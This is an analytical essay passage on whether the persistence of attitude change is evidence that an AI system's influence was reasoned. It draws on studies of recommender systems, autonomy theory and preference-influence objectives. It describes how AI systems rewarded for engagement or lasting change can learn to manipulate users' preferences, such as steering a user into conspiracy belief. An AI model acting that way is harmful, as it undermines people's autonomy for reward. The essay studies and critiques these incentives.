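Before optimisation, the likelihood ratio is 2.3, so learning that a change lasted raises the probability that it was reasoned from 0.20 to 0.37. Most lasting changes are still unreasoned, because unreasoned changes were much more common to begin with. After optimisation, the ratio is 1.2, and persistence is almost no evidence of reasoning. If the system also produces so many more unreasoned changes that the base rate of reasoned change drops to 10 per cent, the probability that a lasting change was reasoned falls to 0.11.

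If 20 per cent of changes are reasoned, the likelihood ratio must exceed 4 for a lasting change to be more likely reasoned than not. With the hit rate still at 70 per cent, that requires a false-alarm rate below 17.5 per cent. Being 90 per cent sure that a lasting change is reasoned requires a false-alarm rate below about 2 per cent.

Nobody has measured these rates for attitude change. The follow-up experiments report only averages, and measuring the rates would also require an independent way to tell which changes were reasoned. Psychologists have no equivalent of the biopsy that doctors can use to check a blood marker. At best, they can distract a random group of readers so that it thinks less on average than another group, but this does not show whether any individual reader's change was reasoned. The base rate is even harder to estimate, because it must differ greatly between settings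 such as a mathematics tutor and a gambling app.

Waiting longer helps with a high false-alarm rate only while unreasoned changes are disappearing faster than reasoned ones. In another invented example, a tenth of the surviving reasoned changes disappear each month. A fifth of the unreasoned changes are permanent, and half of the others disappear each month.

| Months waited | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
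|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 73% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 53% | 21% | 2.5 |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 8% | 20% | 0.4 |

In this example the test works best somewhere between three and six months. A change that lasts two years is more likely to be unreasoned than it was before the test. Real changes may follow quite different curves, but the effects of opinion pieces and political conversations faded quickly at first and then more slowly, so a tester can't assume that a longer wait always gives a better answer.

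### Unreasoned changes that last and reasoned changes that fade

Conditioned liking for something unfamiliar is the clearest case in which persistence could lead us to mistake a shortcut's effect for reasoned change. The Leuven students still preferred certain faces two months after the pairings, though nobody had given them a reason to.

Another kind of false alarm, harder to classify, occurs when people acquire reasons after their attitude has changed. The voter who was nudged by posters and then found policies she admired in the manifesto would pass both a persistence test and a test of reflection, whether or not those policies would have persuaded her on their own.

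The test also misses reasoned changes that fade. Readers forget sound arguments, and the effects of accurate fact-checks often wear off. Some reasoned changes also disappear because the person keeps reasoning. For example, a patient might accept on good evidence that one drug is best for her condition, then change her mind three months later when a larger trial favours another. Her first change fails the persistence test, but a patient who ignored the new trial would pass, so on questions where the evidence changes quickly, the test partly measures stubbornness.

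A change that disappears may also have been random variation in someone's answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines what AI developers should do when the moral judgements they want to use as training data shift over time. It separates legitimate changes, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which developers might want to ignore. It suggests that giving some data more weight could suit legitimate changes, while methods that tolerate noise would suit random fluctuation. Developers can't choose between these remedies without knowing why the judgements changed, and the persistence test was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

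How much these errors matter depends on who uses the test. A regulator that relied on it could clear an advertiser whose conditioning has lasting effects and penalise a fact-checking service whose readers forget what they read. Changing how long an effect must last to pass the test would make one of these errors less common and the other more common.

### Continued contact hides fading

When someone has regular conversations that persuade them, their attitude can seem stable even though the effect of each conversation fades. Users of an AI assistant or a social media feed have such regular contact, so their attitudes can look more durable than they are.

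Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, provide a simple way to see why. They wrote equations for several psychological effects and simulated how users' preferences would respond to a recommender system, the kind of software that selects videos or posts. In their model of mere exposure, each piece of content moves a user's preference a fixed fraction of the way towards it. In their model of hedonic adaptation, the tendency of satisfaction to return to its usual level, the preference moves a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline. Together they give:

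change in preference at each step = a × (content − preference) + b × (baseline − preference)

If the recommender keeps showing the same content, the two pulls eventually balance. Setting the change to zero gives the point where the preference settles:

settled preference = (a × content + b × baseline) ÷ (a + b)

In their simulations, Curmei and colleagues use strengths of 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for the return to baseline. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the content is 1, the preference settles at 0.91. When the content stops, the preference moves back toward baseline, and half of the acquired preference is gone after about 69 steps. If the strength of the return were 0.05, the preference would settle at 0.67, and half would be gone after about 14 steps. Once settled, both preferences stay steady while the content continues, so surveying the users every month would not show that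 one preference would fade five times as fast as the other.

In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, the return to baseline biased the effect of exposure but did not overwhelm it. They do not claim that their equations fit real users' behaviour, and an acquired liking may fade for reasons unrelated to a baseline. But the general problem doesn't depend on their model.

A fair persistence test therefore needs a period without contact, as in drug trials where patients stop one medicine before starting another. It also needs a control group, because attitudes also change for other reasons. In the invented example below, researchers randomly assign people to three groups and measure their support for a policy from 0 to 100.

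| Group | At the start | After one month | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the assistant | 50 | 62 | 61 |
| Stops after the first month | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Never uses it | 50 | 50 | 52 |

Among people who keep using the assistant, 11 of the 12 points remain, which looks like 92 per cent persistence. Those who stopped keep only 4 points, or 33 per cent. But support also rose by 2 points among people who never used the assistant, perhaps because of something in the news. Subtracting that rise from the 4 points leaves a remaining effect of 2 points out of 12, or 17 per cent.

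Researchers must choose at random who stops using an assistant, because people who quit by choice probably liked or believed it less. Kanwal and Tran describe one such experiment with Facebook, run before the 2018 elections in the United States. People randomly assigned to lose access became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. They also read less news, so one cannot tell how much of the fall in polarisation came from the fading of Facebook's earlier influence and how much from missing that month's political stories.

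Even during a strict break, a friend may repeat the assistant's claim, or the person may rehearse it in her own head. It is also hard to ask people to go three months without a system they use for work.

### What a system rewarded for lasting change would learn

If a regulator adopted the persistence test and companies trained their systems to pass it, the false-alarm rate would probably rise, even if nobody discovered a new shortcut.

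Suppose, using the invented figures from the start, that a system uses three shortcuts equally often and that 10, 20 and 60 per cent of the resulting unreasoned changes last. The average is 30 per cent. If developers reward lasting change, training makes the third shortcut more common, because it earns the most reward. Once the system uses only that shortcut, the average has doubled to 60 per cent, although each shortcut is exactly as durable as before.

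Rewarding persistence also favours good arguments, since 70 per cent of their effects last in this example. Which method earns more reward also depends on how many people each one changes in the first place. If an argument changes 15 people in 100 and the shortcut changes 30, the argument produces about 10 lasting changes and the shortcut produces 18. The system would then learn to use the shortcut, although the argument's effects are more durable. Where arguments persuade nearly as many people as shortcuts do, the same reward would push the system towards arguing well.

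Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, showed a related kind of selection in simulation. They represented users' preferences as directions on a circle, with all users starting in roughly the same place. In two other regions, users chose items less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step only, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over a longer period. The long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting preferences and gathered them in one region. The short-horizon recommender did the same, but more weakly.

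To judge whether these shifts were unwelcome, the researchers gave each recommended item three scores, based on users' preferences at the time, their preferences at the start, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The researchers call changes under the random recommender "natural preference shifts" and use them as a stand-in for how preferences would change without the system. They also trained a third recommender on all three scores at once.

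| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. Training the third recommender on all three scores reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and removed the most extreme shifts. The size of this trade-off is informative, though the third recommender's good scores are unsurprising because it was trained to improve them.

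A company would have to estimate such scores, since it can't observe preferences directly. The researchers tried this with a model trained only on users' past choices. For one recommender trained without the penalty, the model estimated a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, but it still ranked that recommender below the penalised one.

The simulation shows that a long-term reward can lead a system to change what people want. The researchers chose a setting in which this would pay, however, and they rewarded engagement, not persistence. A later mathematical result helps to connect the two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe an imaginary user called Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. By Bob's original preferences, the first conspiracy video scores −100. Once it has changed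 him, each further video scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total after H videos is:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This is positive when H exceeds 2, so a system that looks three or more steps ahead will change Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences. If a system can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing someone than by leaving them alone, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change them.

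Their theorem assumes that the new preferences are permanent, which matters for the persistence test. If Bob returned to his old preferences after every video, each video would score −100 and the system would have no reason to show it. Lasting influence has more time to make up for the reward lost in producing it. A system may therefore favour lasting influence even when developers reward only long-term engagement and never measure persistence.

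None of these studies trained an AI system on how long real people's attitudes lasted. The claim that rewarding persistence would select for lasting shortcuts is therefore an inference, supported by a proof about simplified cases and by work with simulated users. It relies on two ordinary assumptions, that shortcuts differ in how long their effects last and that training favours whatever earns reward. An experiment could test the claim by rewarding a system for attitudes measured a month later and then checking which tactics became more common.

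### What the test does well

Most ways of judging influence require information that outsiders lack. A company may keep its model's training secret, and even its engineers may not know why a particular reply was persuasive. University researchers or a regulator can run a persistence test without this information, using a survey, random assignment and enough time to follow up.

Rapid fading is also evidence, in this case that a change was unreasoned. In the first invented example, 60 reasoned and 560 unreasoned changes disappear, so the probability that a vanished change was reasoned is 0.10, half the base rate. Optimisation weakens this evidence too, raising the probability to 0.16. But if the effect of an assistant's advice disappears within days of people's last contact with the assistant, it is hard to argue that it deeply changed their beliefs or values.

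For some purposes, duration matters more than cause. A study of how much a chatbot is altering public opinion, for example, should measure how long its effects last, whether or not they come from reasoning. Even a short-lived change can do permanent damage, because a person may vote, sign a contract or stop taking a medicine before it fades. The follow-up should record what people did as well as what they think.

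Measuring over a longer period can also reveal some bad influence that short-term measures count as success. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system judged only on the next click will keep supplying clickbait, but judging it over a longer period creates an incentive to stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, Carroll and colleagues also show that longer horizons can make more elaborate kinds of influence possible and worthwhile, so no length of follow-up removes every bad incentive.

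Persistence can also be combined with other evidence. If two tests err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a second test has a ratio of 5. With the persistence ratio of 2.33 and a base rate of 20 per cent, the odds that a change was reasoned are 0.25 × 2.33 × 5 = 2.9, a probability of about 0.74. It is difficult to find a second test that does not misclassify the same people as persistence does.

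### Accepting a change after learning its history

One can ask whether people would accept an attitude if they knew how they acquired it, instead of whether they still hold it. The philosopher John Christman developed the best-known criterion of this kind as part of a theory of autonomy, the capacity to live by values and motives that are one's own.

*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original 1991 account of autonomy. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

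Suppose an assistant spends a year placing a bank's name beside its warmest replies. A persistence test measures whether users still prefer the bank some months after the campaign. Christman's test is whether they would have resisted if they had watched the preference form and understood its cause. Many probably would have, so the influence fails his test even if the preference lasts for life.

By 2009 Christman had revised the conditions, which Quante (2012) quotes in full in *Autonomous by default*. The person must be competent to act on the characteristic in question and able to reflect on it critically. The characteristic must also be one she would not feel alienated from if she reflected on it at length, under various conditions and in light of its history. Being alienated from a characteristic means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's own life. Finally,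 the reflection must be free of distortion.

The older version fits the effects of repetition and conditioning better because it applies to any desire, including a preference for one bank. The 2009 version concerns a person's basic values and commitments, which rarely include such a preference, so it is more useful for larger changes, such as an assistant gradually drawing someone into a political movement.

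Quante objects that Christman's idea of alienation is ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the kind that leaves people unable to present a settled sense of themselves, the condition is too weak, because much unwelcome influence is milder than that. If every reservation about oneself counts, hardly anyone is autonomous. Quante instead presumes that people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason to challenge this. Applied to AI systems, this would mean accepting users' new opinions as their own until someone produces evidence of something like hidden conditioning. This approach spares users from justifying every change of mind, but it gives them little protection against undetected methods.

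Another objection is that the influence may also have affected the reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression can taint people's judgements about their own desires as much as the desires themselves. If a judgement about a desire needs checking, so does the judgement that checks it, and so on without end. Philosophers such as Christman have replied by adding conditions on how the reflection takes place. Those conditions would be hard to meet for someone who relies on the same assistant to help her reflect.

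People may also be unable to apply the criterion. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, acknowledges that tests of this kind appear to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The Leuven students, for example, did not attribute any of their new preferences to the pairings. An experimenter can tell people how their preferences were formed, but the studies of warnings showed that people who understand an influence often correct for only part of it.

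Informed reflection can also lead people to reject sound changes. A woman might learn that she first read about animal farming to impress someone she loved. She could feel embarrassed and abandon her vegetarianism, even though the arguments she found were good. How a belief began is separate from how well it is supported, and someone who reflects on the first may forget to consider the second.

### Varying the arguments and revealing the method

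To test whether people responded to reasons, a researcher can vary the strength of the arguments, as in the 1981 experiment with strong and weak arguments for an exam policy. If the strong arguments shift opinion by 10 points and the weak ones by 2, the merits of the arguments mattered a good deal. If the weak ones shift it by 9, most of the change came from something else.

This measures the process more directly than persistence does, and it takes an hour instead of several months. It also has some philosophical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts in which people are autonomous if they have a general capacity to respond to reasons, even if they don't endorse their own desires. On these accounts, someone can be autonomous without ever having examined where her preferences came from.

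The weakness of this test is that a strong argument can still be false. Petty and Cacioppo identified strong arguments by checking that people who thought about them had mostly favourable thoughts. In the studies of AI persuasion, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, so users might respond to apparent quality and pass the test while believing false claims. A tester could make the test more demanding by varying the truth of the claims and giving people the means to check them. Like most experiments, it would still measure how a group responded to a system, so it couldn't establish whether any one person's change of mind was reasoned.

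An even simpler test is disclosure, in which the tester tells people how the system influences them and observes whether it still does. Influence that depends on secrecy should shrink. If the influence doesn't shrink, people may be content with it, or they may object but be unable to resist it.

The tester should therefore also ask people whether they want to be influenced this way. A runner may happily let an app use cheerful music to make her look forward to training. If another user says she dislikes the method and her attitude shifts anyway, the case against the influence is strong, however long its effects last. Disclosure also has to come close enough to the influence for people to connect the two, or a sleeper effect may follow.

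All three alternatives require information or control that a simple follow-up survey does not. Testing informed reflection requires an accurate account of how the change came about. Testers also need to control what the system says in order to vary its arguments, and they need to know its method in order to disclose it. A company could do all of this for its own products, but an outside researcher may have to start by measuring persistence.

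### Whose judgement counts when preferences change

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they choose a system's objective. If a system can change what people want, "give people what they want" is ambiguous, because the person before the change and the person after it may disagree. Carroll and colleagues extended the standard mathematical model of an AI system's decisions so that a person's preferences are part of the situation and the system's actions can change them. They then compared eight possible objectives, five of which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. Each of the eight either gave the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful.

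| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Manipulation is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system can lock in early preferences that the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system has no reason to help people improve on that path |
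| Every set of preferences the person could reach | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

Of the other three objectives, one rules out any departure from how preferences would have developed without the system, one restricts the system to the next step, and one treats a single set of preferences as the correct one.

The persistence test most closely resembles judging by the person's final preferences, because it relies on the judgment of someone the system has already influenced. Carroll and colleagues warn that judging this way amounts to "carte blanche" for influence. For example, Bob the conspiracy theorist approves of his videos and would still approve of them at every follow-up.

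Deferring to a person's earlier preferences is not safe either. The paper uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. For the same reason, one can't simply reverse the persistence test and treat every lasting departure from someone's earlier views as a harm.

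*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A test with many false alarms would let illegitimate changes through, and one with many misses would block legitimate ones. The last objective in the table avoids harm to any version of the person but produces many misses. It permits influence only when the outcome is at least as good, by every set of preferences the person could come to have, as if the system had done nothing. A tutor who changed a teenager's ambitions might well fail that test.

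Kanwal and Tran respond by combining several limits. Their condition of reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back with the preferences she has at the end, would not much rather things had gone differently. On its own this has the same flaw as the persistence test. They therefore add that a system must not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape people's preferences, and that it may move those preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone:

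total influence = sum, over all time steps, of the distance between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a comparison policy

The total has to stay within a fixed budget, and each step has its own limit. The comparison can be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The system should also avoid stirring up conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

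The condition on factual error would exclude some lasting influence, such as repeating a false claim until people believe it. But the bank's campaign could satisfy all five conditions. A customer who comes to slightly prefer the bank because it was paired with pleasant things need not hold a false belief or feel any inner conflict, and she may be quite satisfied when she looks back. The conditions limit how far and how fast a system moves people, but put few limits on the methods it uses. Kanwal and Tran also leave open the size of the budget and the choice of comparison, and a large enough budget would permit almost any gradual influence.

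The persistence test would count a longer-lasting shift as more likely to be legitimate, but the influence budget requires more justification for it. The budget's formula adds up the distance at every step, so a shift of 2 units that disappears after one step uses 2 units of the budget, while the same shift lasting ten steps uses 20.
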